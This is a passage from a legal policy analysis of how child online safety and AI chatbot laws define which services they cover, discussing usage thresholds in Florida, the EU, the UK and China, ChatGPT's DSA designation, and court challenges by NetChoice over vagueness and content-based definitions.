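A minimum age of 13 makes the most sense for COPPA, which protects only children under 13. A general assistant is probably not directed to them, so the company's duties depend on actual knowledge that a user is under 13. But people tell chatbots a lot about themselves. If a user writes that she is 11 and needs help with her homework, and the company stores the conversation, it has arguably collected information that establishes her age. The company could answer that no employee read the message, or that users often pretend to be someone else. It would find it much harder to explain away a signal from her device that she is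 under 13.

Under the Design Code, the minimum age in an assistant's terms matters much less than who uses it. There are about 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, so Pew's figure for ChatGPT suggests that roughly 12 million of them used it in 2025. That is a significant number by any ordinary meaning, but it is less clearly a significant share of users. If an assistant had 150 million American users, 12 million teenagers would be 8 percent of them.

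Indicator D could also cover an assistant that hardly any teenagers use. If a popular assistant meets indicator B, a rival that does much the same things is "substantially similar" to it, so the rival is covered too. Even if the rival has a minimum age of 18 and solid evidence that its users are adults, it could still have to estimate ages or give everyone the children's privacy settings. This prevents a new company from waiting until children use its product to protect them, but it is over-inclusive for a product that keeps children out.

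The new Design Code also makes the definition of a companion chatbot somewhat less important in California. Businesses it covers have to take reasonable steps to prevent four kinds of harm to children, including severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm, and Adam's Law uses essentially the same four. If a covered business offers a general assistant that falls outside Adam's Law because it isn't a companion, the business would still have to take steps to prevent those harms, but Adam's Law's time limits and audits wouldn't apply. Adam's Law has no minimum size, so it could cover the five-person companion app even though the Design Code might not, since the Code covers only businesses above certain levels of revenue or personal data.

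The minimum age matters most under Adam's Law, because most of its duties apply only to operators that allow children. Stating a minimum age in the terms of use is not enough. The operator must also determine users' ages, or protect all of them as children, and publish a description of how it does this. If a phone's age signal shows that a user is 14 and the assistant keeps talking to him, the company can hardly claim that it prohibits children.

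## Covering services by how much they are used

California's Design Code does not specify how many child users are "significant". Florida's 2024 social media law, HB 3, sets exact thresholds based on how long children spend on a service as well as whether they use it, while most other usage triggers only count users. Covered platforms may not give accounts to children under 14 and need a parent's consent for those aged 14 or 15. In November 2025, the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce the law while a court challenge continued.

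### Florida's four conditions

The statute, reproduced in the Florida Senate's *Social media use for minors* (2024), defines a social media platform as an online forum, website or app that meets all of these conditions:

- It lets users upload content or see other users' content or activity.
- At least 10 percent of its daily active users under 16 spend an average of two hours or more a day on it, counting only the days when they use it.
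- It uses algorithms that analyze information about users to select content for them.
- It has at least one of five "addictive features": infinite scrolling, push notifications, counts of other people's reactions or shares, video that plays automatically, or live-streaming.

The law excludes services whose "exclusive function" is email or direct messaging. A messaging service that offers any other feature loses this exclusion under the state's rule, *Social Media Use for Minors* (Florida Administrative Code, 2025).

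Nearly every large social network lets users post, selects content by algorithm and sends notifications, so coverage mostly depends on the usage condition. "Daily active users" are people in the United States who used the service on at least 80 percent of the days in the past 12 months (292 days). A child who watches videos for six hours every Saturday and Sunday uses the service on about 104 days a year, so she is not a daily active user. If the service is too new to have a 12-month record, the period is the previous month.

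The 10 percent is a share of the daily active users under 16, not of all daily active users. The statute applies it to "the daily active users who are younger than 16 years of age". A House analysis of an earlier bill, HB 1, published by the Florida Senate, supports this reading. It mentions a platform's daily active users under 16 and then refers to 10 percent of "such daily active users".

Suppose a video app has 5 million daily active users, of whom 400,000 are under 16. Ten percent of those children is 40,000. If 45,000 of them average two hours or more a day, the share is 11.25 percent and the app meets the condition. If 39,000 do, the share is 9.75 percent, and the law does not cover the app even if it has all five addictive features. If the 10 percent were a share of all daily users, the app could not meet the condition, because it would need 500,000 heavy users under 16 and has only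 400,000 users that age.

Because the test is a percentage, it measures how intensely children use a service, not how many of them use it. An app with 1,000 daily users under 16 meets the condition if 100 of them are heavy users. A network with 10 million daily users under 16, 900,000 of them heavy users, does not, because the share is 9 percent. The test is a reasonable way to identify products that children find hard to stop using, but it can leave out the service with the most heavy users. A drafter could fix that by adding an alternative, such as "10 percent or 100,000 children, whichever is lower".

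Nebraska uses a different percentage in LB 504, a 2025 law on children's online safety. CSG Midwest's *Nebraska among states with new laws in 2025* (2025) explains that the law exempts services with actual knowledge that fewer than 2 percent of their users are minors. A company needs that knowledge to claim the exemption so, unlike under COPPA, it gains nothing by avoiding learning its users' ages.

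Florida's definition might also cover some chatbots. Ohio's and Australia's social media laws require interaction between users, but Florida's first condition is met if users can upload content, and many people upload photos to chatbots. A companion app could also send push notifications, and children could spend two hours a day on it. The best defense for the company behind the app would be that its chatbot writes replies and does not "select content". Florida's rule supports this defense, since it describes algorithms mainly as tools for ranking and sorting material.

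Two days before Florida's social media law took effect on January 1, 2025, Central Florida Public Media's *Florida's social media law takes effect January 1* (2024) reported that it was still unclear which sites the law covered. Anyone can see whether an app plays videos automatically, but only the company knows how long young users spend on it. The state's rule defines automatic video and push notifications but gives no method for measuring users' hours or ages.

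### Thresholds based on audience size

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, mental well-being and elections. They must also have independent audits every year and give approved researchers access to data. Smaller platforms have only the Act's general duties.

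The UK's Online Safety Act combines user numbers with functions. The regulations that set its thresholds, the UK Government's *The Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B* (2025), put a service in Category 1 if it has more than 34 million monthly UK users and an algorithm that affects which posts people see. If users can also forward or share posts, more than 7 million is enough. The lower figure presumably reflects how quickly sharing can spread harmful material.

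| Rule | Users | Other conditions | Effect of reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million a month in the EU | Online platform or search engine | Risk assessments, audits, data access |
| UK, Category 1 | Over 34 million a month in the UK | Recommender algorithm | Extra duties |
| UK, Category 1 (alternative) | Over 7 million | Recommender algorithm and sharing | Extra duties |
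| UK, Category 2A | Over 7 million | Search engine, with an exception for some specialized ones | Extra duties |
| UK, Category 2B | Over 3 million | Direct messages between users | Extra duties |
| Utah HB 286 (bill) | 1 million a month | Minors likely to use it; developer above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Child protection plan |
| Nebraska LB 1083 (as introduced) | 1 million a month | Minors likely to use it; provider with $25 million revenue | Child protection plan |
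| China's rules on human-like AI | 1 million registered or 100,000 a month | Continuing emotional interaction | Safety assessment |

Requiring services to have a particular function as well as a minimum number of users narrows a law's coverage only if the function is uncommon. The UK's Category 2B requires private messaging, which a great many sites offer. The *Register of categorised services*, published by the regulator Ofcom, lists the parenting forum Mumsnet, the fitness app Strava and the car marketplace Autotrader in that category.

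The two American bills defined a "covered chatbot" as a service that lets ordinary people hold human-like conversations with a foundation model, that minors are foreseeably likely to use, and that has at least a million monthly active users. A general assistant would meet this definition whether or not it acts as a companion. The Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent LB1083* (2026) describes the bill's child safety and public safety provisions as intended to cover "the most widely used chatbots" and the most advanced AI systems.

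The bills put duties on different companies. Utah's *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) required a child protection plan only from a large frontier developer that operates a covered chatbot. A companion app with 5 million users would have had no such duty if it ran on a model licensed from someone else. Under Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026), that app's maker would have needed a plan if it had revenue of at least $25 million, regardless of who trained the model. If the maker earned $4 per user per year, its revenue would have been $20 million, and it would not have needed a plan.

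Neither definition specified where the million users had to be. Nebraska has about 2 million people, so a million users in the state would be half its population, while a million users worldwide would be a modest audience for an app. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) incorrectly described the threshold as 10 million users in the United States. The bill would have let Nebraska's attorney general update the definition of a large chatbot provider by regulation, but not the definition of "covered chatbot", which contained the million-user figure.

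Neither user threshold became law in this form. The committee replaced the text of the Nebraska bill with another proposal on human-like chatbots, and its summary of the new text mentions no minimum number of users. Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) lists the Utah bill as still filed in the House, with the last action on March 6, 2026.

Under China's rules for AI companion services, the number of users determines when a covered service needs a new safety assessment, not whether the rules apply to it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules, in force since July 15, 2026, cover AI services of any size that simulate human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction to the public. A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch, again when it reaches 1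 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and after a major change that results from new technology.

### ChatGPT's status in the EU

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The extra duties that come with designation begin in January 2027. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that companies supply the user figures themselves and that the Commission publishes them without endorsing how they were calculated.

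The Act's top tier covers only online platforms and search engines, so ChatGPT's number of users was not enough to bring it under that tier. The Commission also had to decide that a chatbot that writes answers and sometimes searches the web is a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Act defines a search engine as a service that can, in principle, search all websites. They had proposed treating ChatGPT as a search engine in 2023, when it was about to gain access to the web. A companion app that neither searches the web nor publishes its users' content might pass 45 million users without belonging to either category.

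Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that the 159.1 million figure counts only users of ChatGPT's search function, not its whole EU audience. It is unclear whether the Act's heaviest duties extend to conversations that involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case that they do, because OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems" as well as from the designated service. On that reading, OpenAI would have to examine the effects of a lonely teenager's nightly conversations with ChatGPT, whereas it might otherwise have to examine only his searches.

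In the UK, Ofcom put ChatGPT Search in Category 2A but said explicitly that it had not found that the extra duties apply to the chatbot when its output is not search content. A law meant to address emotional dependence should therefore name conversational AI as a covered category before setting a user threshold. Otherwise the regulator may spend its effort fitting the product into a category designed for other risks.

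### Total harm and risk per user

The best argument for a usage trigger is that a widely used product can hurt more people. If two chatbots are equally dangerous to each user, the one with a hundred times as many users will cause about a hundred times as much harm. Some harms, such as the distortion of an election, also depend partly on reaching a large audience.

A usage threshold also spares small firms the cost of duties designed for large ones. If an independent audit costs $500,000, that is one cent per user for a service with 50 million users and $10 per user for one with 50,000. The threshold also lets a regulator concentrate on a few companies. The EU's top tier had 28 services after the August designations.

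The argument is weaker when products differ in how dangerous they are to each user. Suppose a general assistant has 50 million users and contributes to one serious injury per million users each year, or 50 in total. A companion app with 50,000 users encourages self-harm much more often and contributes to 200 serious injuries per million users each year, or 10 in total. A law with a threshold of one million users would cover the assistant, which contributes to more injuries overall, but would miss the app, even though the risk to each of its users is 200 times as great. Twenty such apps, none of them covered, would together have a million users and contribute to 200 serious injuries a year.

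These figures are invented, but a drafter has to find out whether most harm comes from a few popular products with similar designs. If it does, a user threshold works well. It works badly if small companies compete by offering what the large ones have stopped offering, such as a romantic partner for 14-year-olds. It would also miss the laboratory model described at the start, which has only a few hundred users.

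A threshold based on user numbers can also cover services whose design poses little risk. Wikipedia is on Ofcom's list of services that have at least 75 percent of the users needed for Category 1 and meet the conditions on functions. A popular encyclopedia and a popular video app may reach the same number of people but hold their attention differently. Florida's two-hour test distinguishes between them better than a simple count, but it requires data on children's ages and how long they spend on each service.

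### How late a usage trigger acts

A usage trigger applies only once a service has become popular, and the legal process then takes more time. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI had disclosed an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, already far above the threshold. In February 2026 the Commission was aiming to decide by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. It decided five months after that target, and OpenAI then had four months to comply. The extra duties will start about 15 months after the disclosure, even though nobody disputed that ChatGPT had enough users.

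Averaging adds to the delay. The UK uses the mean number of monthly users over six months. If a new app has 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 15 million UK users in its first six months, its mean is about 6.7 million. The app is below the 7 million threshold even though it had more than twice that many users in the sixth month.

Florida's definition can be slower still for an established service. If a two-year-old app becomes popular with children on September 1, none of the new users can reach 292 days of use until the following June. Until then, the 10 percent is calculated only from children who were already using the app almost every day. A shorter period would respond faster, but a service could then come under the law during a brief fad and fall outside it a few months later.

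Even when a law averages user numbers over a long period, some services remain close to the threshold. Roblox declared 46.6 million EU users, so a fall of about 3.5 percent would put it below the EU threshold with no change to its games or safety measures. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult site, in May 2025, and the site's extra duties ended four months later. A drafter can reduce how often services move in and out of the category by setting a lower threshold for leaving it than for entering it.

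The delay matters less if the law already applies to smaller services. In China, a companion app needs a safety assessment before it has any users and another as it grows. The EU's general duties likewise applied to ChatGPT before its designation. A chatbot law could require every operator to have a suicide protocol from the first day and require audits only of those with many users. Ofcom's list of growing services imposes no extra duties, but a chatbot law could use a similar list to make services at 75 percent of the threshold start their risk assessments.

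A law can also apply a time threshold to each user instead of to the whole service. China's rules require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and SB 243 requires one every three hours for known minors. Such a duty applies to heavy users of even a very small app from the first day. Per-user thresholds work better for reminders and limits on use, which software can apply automatically, than for audits, which a company has to arrange for the whole service.

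## Writing a definition that survives in court

Technology companies often sue to block American online safety laws, and they commonly challenge the scope clause. Many of the lawsuits come from NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix. In 2025 a federal judge in Georgia counted at least eight other state laws that NetChoice had challenged, and courts had blocked nearly all of them. In 2026, however, appeals courts sided mostly with the states in cases from California, Ohio, Florida and Georgia.

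A company can challenge a definition by arguing that it makes the law void for vagueness, meaning that ordinary people have to guess what the law covers or that officials can apply it however they like. The company can also argue that the definition makes the law content-based, because coverage depends on the topic or message of what a service publishes. Fixing one problem can cause the other. For example, a list of subjects that appeal to children would make "likely to be accessed by children" clearer, but coverage would then depend on subject matter.

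A content-based law usually has to pass strict scrutiny, and few do. The state must prove that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. A content-neutral law that burdens speech faces only intermediate scrutiny, which it survives if it serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

Companies argue that a content-based scope clause triggers strict scrutiny of every duty in the law, even duties unrelated to content. A district court accepted this argument about California's Design Code and blocked the whole statute. On appeal, the state told the Ninth Circuit that the definition "does not regulate anything" and only identifies which businesses have duties. That goes too far, since a law that required permits only for political newspapers would burden political speech even if its permit rules were neutral. But the size of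 the burden depends on the duties, and the Ninth Circuit suggested that companies should challenge the duties they object to directly.

### What a facial challenge has to prove

NetChoice usually brings facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole rather than just its application to one party. The challenger normally has to show that the law has no valid applications. In free speech cases, the challenger only has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

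In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on social media, the Supreme Court explained how to make this comparison. A court first works out which activities, by which companies, the law regulates. It then decides which of those applications violate the First Amendment and weighs them against the rest. The two sides argued mostly about the obvious case, a social network choosing which posts to show. The laws might also have covered private messages, online marketplaces or payment services, where the answer could differ.

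Suppose a definition covers 200 services. Forty of them select and arrange posts, and the law unconstitutionally restricts how they do it. The other 160 sell rides, tickets or lessons, and the law only limits the data they collect. A facial challenge would probably fail, but the 40 services could still bring as-applied challenges, which concern only their own treatment. In a facial challenge, the challenger has to describe all 200 services before the court can weigh the law's unconstitutional applications against the rest, and the court does not simply count services.

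In a 2025 ruling on SB 976, California's law on personalized feeds, the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that this task might be "daunting, if not impossible", because new apps and functions keep appearing. It still required NetChoice to try, since the group had chosen to challenge the law as a whole. This gives legislatures an odd incentive to add harmless applications to a law, because they make it harder to challenge on its face.

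A facial challenge can still succeed if a provision raises the same problem for everyone it covers. In 2024 the same court upheld an order against the Design Code's requirement that businesses report on risks to children from their services. Every covered business would have had to give its opinion on whether it exposed children to harm, so the court could decide the challenge without a list of the services covered.

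### The vagueness challenge to Ohio's law

Ohio's law requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account on a covered service. The first part of its scope clause lists the four social functions. The second part covers whether the service targets children or can expect them to use it, and lists eleven optional factors for deciding this. The law exempts services whose users interact only by reviewing products or by commenting on content from an "established and widely recognized media outlet".

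In April 2025 a district court blocked the law, partly because it found that the second part, the factors, and the media exemption were vague. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

Judge Clay accepted much of NetChoice's criticism. He saw no clear line between the subjects, advertisements or celebrities that attract children and those that do not, and he noted that the attorney general could consider factors outside the list. Ohio pointed out that its factors closely match COPPA's, but Clay did not see how that made them clearer. He also gave little weight to the 90 days Ohio allows for correcting violations. Only companies in "substantial compliance" get that time, and a company that did not know the law covered it is unlikely to have complied with most of it.

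Clay upheld the definition anyway, because NetChoice had to show that it was vague in all its applications. The vagueness test is stricter for laws that affect speech, but somewhat looser for laws that, like Ohio's, have only civil penalties. Clay began with the four social functions, which in his view describe social media companies. NetChoice had not named any service with all four functions that was genuinely unsure whether to expect children. Goodreads hosts discussions among teenage readers, and TikTok and YouTube have special services and policies for children under 13.

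He dealt with the media exemption in the same way. Breitbart and the Onion might be unsure whether they are "widely recognized", but neither seems to have the four social functions, so neither needs the exemption. X and Facebook have those functions, but their users clearly do much more than comment on news.

Clay was more worried about enforcement. The attorney general can start an investigation whenever he "has reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and cooperating is expensive even if the company is innocent. But a court has to find a violation before it imposes a penalty, and the test, which Clay described as "perhaps blurry at the edges", is more objective than a ban on "controversial" advertisements would be.

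Judge Batchelder thought the definition was clear. The factors only help to apply the standard, so in her view it does not matter whether they are vague. Ordinary people understand what it means for a website to target children or to expect them. Courts have accepted similar wording in orders that keep offenders away from places where children gather. NetChoice argued that a website cannot distinguish its appeal to 15-year-olds from its appeal to 16-year-olds. Batchelder answered that it does not have to, because a service that can expect 15-year-olds is covered whoever else uses it. She added that a definition can be very broad without being vague.

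Judge Ritz dissented on free speech grounds and did not reach the vagueness question.

Ohio's definition is a risky model even though it survived. Clay's reasoning leaves room for an as-applied challenge by a company that the definition does not clearly include or exclude. A 2015 Supreme Court decision also made Batchelder doubt that a challenger still has to show vagueness in every application. If she is right, the uncertainty that Clay described would matter more in the next case. Her own reasoning would give the definition more protection, but no other judge joined it.

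The first part of the definition is safer to copy. Texas's HB 18 has a similar list, covering services that let users interact socially, create a profile and post content that others can see. According to the Fifth Circuit's ruling on the law, *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (Douglas, 2026), a district court found that definition clear enough.

### Vague duties in California

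In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit found several provisions of California's Design Code vague, but these provisions set out duties and were not part of the scope clause. One prohibited businesses from using a child's personal information in a way they knew, or had reason to know, was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. Others allowed certain uses of data only if the business had a compelling reason to believe the use served "the best interests of children". The court also blocked a rule against "dark patterns", designs that undermine users' choices.

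California gave clear examples of harm, such as using a child's information to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. The court was more concerned about whether sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings would count. A family court can decide what is best for a child because it has evidence about that child, but a website would have to decide in advance for every child who might use it. It could break the law if a single one suffered. The words "reason to know" did not solve the problem, because a company cannot know that it is causing a material detriment without knowing what counts as one.

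Judge Clay might have decided this differently, because California's examples are clear applications of the law, and under his approach a few clear applications are enough to defeat a facial challenge. The Ninth Circuit did not require vagueness in every application, so courts in Ohio may uphold wording that courts in California strike down.

### Definitions that single out social media

Before the appeals courts ruled, district courts in several states found that definitions of social media were content-based. The Ninth Circuit summarized their reasons.

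| State and case | Distinction that the district court found content-based |
|---|---|
| Arkansas, *NetChoice v. Griffin* | Whether people use the platform primarily to interact socially with other profiles |
| Utah, *NetChoice v. Reyes* | Social interaction, as opposed to shopping, news, entertainment, education or business |
| Texas, two cases on HB 18 | Social speech, as opposed to other interactions |
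| Mississippi, *NetChoice v. Fitch* | Social interaction, as opposed to news, sports, commerce or online video games |
| Ohio, *NetChoice v. Yost* | Exemptions for product reviews and widely recognized media |
| Georgia, *NetChoice v. Carr* | Users' content, as opposed to the service's own |

These courts reasoned that a legislature chooses between kinds of speech when it regulates "social" services but leaves out news or sports sites. The definition in *Griffin* failed because coverage depended on a platform's primary use, and judging whether that use is social requires looking at what people do and say there. Primary-purpose tests in chatbot laws could have the same problem.

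The states' best answer is that people can interact socially about anything. A law that covers a social network treats two friends' conversations alike whether they discuss football, an election or a recipe. The Ninth Circuit accepted a version of this argument in its 2025 ruling on SB 976. NetChoice argued the law was content-based because it focused on social media. The court replied that "social media platform" was only shorthand, since the law applied to websites with personalized feeds whether they offered social interaction or other content.

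This answer is much weaker for exemptions, because a list that exempts news, sports and commerce distinguishes by subject even if the main definition does not. Clay and Ritz agreed that Ohio's law was content-based. They objected to factors such as subject matter, music and celebrities, and to the exemption for comments on news, which favors one subject. Neither objected to the four social functions. Under Sixth Circuit precedent, an exemption can make a law content-based if officials have to consider a topic to apply it.

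### How Ohio's law survived

Clay and Ritz drew different conclusions from that finding. Under strict scrutiny, a court checks the scope clause for over-inclusion and under-inclusion, and either is a legal defect. Both judges compared the law with a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

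Clay concluded that Ohio's law passed strict scrutiny. Unlike the video game law, it did not restrict which ideas children could see, and Ohio had better evidence of harm, including a report by the US Surgeon General. He acknowledged that the law might cover some sites without harmful features, but NetChoice had not said which of its members those were. He also accepted Ohio's argument that the content-based provisions narrowed the law to services likely to harm children.

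Ritz thought *Brown* decided the case. Ohio's law covers a whole category of websites whether or not they have addictive features, which makes it over-inclusive. It is also under-inclusive because a parent has to consent only once, after which the child can use the site without further oversight. He could not see how one consent form would prevent lost sleep, depression or addiction.

| Judge | Is the definition vague? | Is the law content-based? | Decision |
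|---|---|---|---|
| Clay | For some services, but not for all | Yes, but it passes strict scrutiny | For Ohio |
| Batchelder | No | Doubtful, but she did not decide | For Ohio |
| Ritz | Did not reach the question | Yes, and it fails strict scrutiny | For NetChoice |

Batchelder's vote depended on *Moody*. NetChoice and Ohio had agreed to skip discovery, when each side obtains evidence from the other. After the Supreme Court decided *Moody*, the district court asked whether the record needed more work, and NetChoice said it was sufficient. Batchelder found that the record did not establish everything the law covered. For example, the law could apply to both private messaging and curated feeds, and private messaging might have less protection.

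Ritz answered that Ohio's definition was narrow enough to make such a catalog unnecessary. The definition left out email, marketplaces and ride-hailing, and every service it covered had to turn away children who lacked parental consent, so the free speech question was the same for each service. A narrow definition can make a law easier to justify, but it can also make the law easier to challenge on its face.

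The disagreement was also about whose rights counted. Ritz would have let NetChoice argue for its members' child users, as courts have let booksellers argue for their customers. Clay and Batchelder refused because companies that profit from children's attention have a conflict of interest. Children could bring their own case, in which the question of access would look much more similar across services.

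### Definitions based on audience data

California's Design Code covers services that children are likely to use, and NetChoice argued that this definition too was content-based. The Ninth Circuit examined the law's six indicators separately and distinguished the data behind the two audience indicators from the content a service publishes.

NetChoice replied that a service's audience depends largely on its content, but the court noted that NetChoice offered neither legal authority nor evidence for this claim. Content does partly shape an audience, since a cartoon channel attracts children because it shows cartoons. However, almost any fact about an audience depends partly on content, and a law based on how many children use a service applies the same test to a cartoon channel, a sports site and a payment app.

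The court was more doubtful about the indicators that concern advertisements marketed to children and design elements such as cartoons and celebrities. It thought these may require a company to review its own content. It did not decide whether they make the law content-based, because NetChoice had not shown how the whole definition worked across the services it covers.

California therefore won because NetChoice had not proved its case. The court did not rule that the definition is constitutional, and it sent the case back to the district court, where NetChoice could offer more evidence. NetChoice had also brought as-applied claims, which were not part of the appeal.

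The court lifted the order against the law's age estimation requirement for similar reasons. It was not clear that the requirement kept anyone from seeing any content, because a business could avoid estimating ages by giving all users the privacy protections meant for children.

### Florida's definition by features and use

Florida's HB 3 received the strongest endorsement from a court. Judge Mark Walker blocked the law in June 2025, but in November an Eleventh Circuit panel voted two to one to let the state enforce it during the appeal (Calvert, 2026, *Restricting Minors’ Access to Social Media*). The trade groups NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that the law targeted websites for their "social subject matter". Judge Branch answered, in a passage quoted by CBS News, that the law defines platforms "by reference to a form of expression, not a subject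 matter".

On October 14, 2026, the court ruled for Florida again, this time unanimously. White (2026), in *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*, reported that the judges considered the law likely content-neutral and likely to pass intermediate scrutiny. They noted that it applies only to platforms that "induce heavy use by children" and have both algorithms and an addictive feature. The court also observed that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected", according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026). The law applies the same criteria to both networks, though they are known for very different content.

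The conditions on features and hours of use did not refer to any topic, so Florida's law avoided strict scrutiny. They also limited the law to services that children use heavily, which helped it pass the easier test, intermediate scrutiny. Content neutrality alone was not enough, because Walker had also applied intermediate scrutiny and still blocked the law.

Civil liberties groups opposed Florida. TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy think tank, argued that recommendations and endless scrolling are "basic editorial judgments" and that the law deserved strict scrutiny. The first point has support, since *Moody* treats the curation of a feed as protected expression and Clay accepted this too. But a law can burden protected speech without being content-based. Florida's definition treats an endless feed of chess problems the same as an endless feed of political videos.

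The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Wikimedia Foundation also supported the challengers, in a brief by Tilley, Eidelman and colleagues (2025). Their side's most serious objection is the law's effect on children. In a November 2025 dissent, Judge Rosenbaum wrote that the law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all". Florida bans accounts for children under 14 even if their parents approve. A neutral definition does not reduce that burden, so the number of services it covers matters a great deal.

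Utah, 26 other states and the District of Columbia supported Florida in *Brief for Amici Curiae State of Utah, 26 Other States* (Purser, 2025). A similar number of legislatures might copy a definition that survives in court.

### Cases still open

The day after the Florida ruling, the Eleventh Circuit also let Georgia enforce its social media law, because NetChoice had not shown that it was likely to win (Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*). That lifted an order from one of the district courts that had found a social media definition content-based.

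The Florida and Georgia rulings are preliminary. Florida's case returns to the district court in Tallahassee, and NetChoice said in October that it was "evaluating all of our options". A district court applied strict scrutiny to Virginia's social media law, and that case reached the Fourth Circuit in March 2026.

In July 2026, the Fifth Circuit avoided the constitutional questions about Texas's HB 18. It left in place the order blocking the law's duty to filter harmful content away from minors, but only because a federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, overrides that duty. As Douglas explained, the court also found that students and other users had no standing to challenge several provisions, because the law regulates platforms, not users. A state may therefore be unable to enforce a duty even if the law's definition survives every constitutional challenge.

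In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to stop Mississippi from enforcing a similar law during an appeal. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the decision but wrote that enforcement "would likely violate" the First Amendment under the Court's precedents.

### Drafting an AI law after these rulings

None of these cases concerned a chatbot or a frontier model, so their consequences for AI laws can only be inferred. They also did not decide whether any of a chatbot's replies are protected speech. A careful drafter should assume courts will protect at least some of them.

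The Ohio case suggests starting a definition with functions that anyone can check and using open-ended terms only to narrow it. California's SB 243 does this poorly, because in practice its coverage depends on an undefined phrase about "social needs". Under Clay's approach, a facial challenge would probably still fail, because an app that advertises AI partners clearly qualifies. A shoe shop with a chatty support bot would have a better argument that the definition is vague as applied to it.

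A drafter could also give companies near the edge of the definition some time to comply. Ohio's period for correcting violations was of little use because a company had to be in substantial compliance first. A better version would cover a company that reasonably believed the law did not apply to it, and would start when the state told the company that it did.

A definition is least likely to be content-based if it relies on audience data, hours of use and technical features such as memory or push notifications. New York's 2025 definition includes whether a chatbot remembers earlier sessions, which has nothing to do with topic. But it also includes whether the chatbot asks emotional questions or discusses personal matters, and an enforcer has to read what the chatbot says to decide that. New York could argue, as Florida did about social media, that the last two criteria describe a way of interacting.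 That argument seems reasonable for a simulated relationship as a whole and weaker for a list of emotional topics.

Exemptions need as much care as the main definition. SB 243's exemption for video game characters depends on what the characters can discuss, so officials have to consider topics when they apply it. An American copy of Australia's exclusions for games, education, health and product reviews would face the same objection, and Mississippi's law shows how a court might respond. Even an exemption for customer service is somewhat risky, because the Supreme Court has treated some laws that define speech by its function or purpose as content-based.

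The earlier proposal to exempt customer service bots if they limit personal dialogue has this weakness too. It would be safer to exempt bots that send no unrequested messages and keep no memory of a customer's conversations beyond what they need to handle an order. The law would then miss a bot that flirts with customers but doesn't remember the conversations, a gap the drafter would accept to make the law easier to defend.

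Vague duties are a legal risk even when the scope clause is clear. New York's second chatbot law bans "flattery or sycophancy" toward minors, which resembles the wording that failed in California. The default limit of one hour per session in Adam's Law is much clearer. California's new Design Code refers to "severe" and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm. That should exclude hurt feelings, but companies may still dispute how severe a harm has to be.

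Whether a definition survives in court also depends on the effect of the duties attached to it. The Ninth Circuit's lenient view of age estimation may not extend to Adam's Law, because applying its protections to everyone would also restrict adults' conversations. Judges are likely to examine a definition most closely when meeting it triggers a ban, as in the GUARD Act.

A frontier-AI law that uses thresholds for training operations and revenue is less vulnerable to either attack, because the thresholds are precise and apply regardless of the subject of a model's output. Companies could still challenge the law's duties, since these laws require them to publish statements about risk, and the Ninth Circuit blocked California's requirement that businesses report on risks to children. But that requirement made businesses judge the content they showed to children, whereas a frontier developer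 mostly has to describe its own tests and security.

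## Measuring whether a service is covered

A threshold of a million users is only as clear as the method for counting them. Companies know how many accounts they have and how much money they make, but a trigger based on users or usage may also require them to know how many different people use a service, where those people are, how long they stay and how many are children. The EU's courts have heard several disputes about counting people. Counting children is harder, because the errors in age estimates can be larger than the share of children to be detected.

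### People, accounts and devices

Laws usually set user thresholds as a number of people, while a company's logs record accounts, browsers and devices. One person may look like several if they use an app on a phone, visit the website on a laptop without logging in, and return after deleting cookies. A family of four that shares an account looks like one person.

Suppose a service records 60 million devices a month in the EU. If its average user has 1.3 devices, it has about 46.2 million users, just above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. If the average is 1.5 devices, it has only 40 million. Its legal status depends on the assumed number of devices per user, which the service may not be able to check from its own logs.

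With a threshold based on time, the same mistake has the opposite effect, because it makes each person's use look lighter. Say a 14-year-old spends 70 minutes a day on a video app on her phone and another 60 on a tablet where she is not logged in. Her total of 130 minutes makes her a heavy user under Florida's two-hour test, but a company that counts devices would see two users, neither of whom reaches two hours.

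A time threshold also needs a definition of use. A video that keeps playing after a child has fallen asleep adds hours if the company counts the time an app is open, but not if it counts only the time someone is touching the screen. With a chatbot, a three-minute pause could mean that the user is reading a long answer or has left the room.

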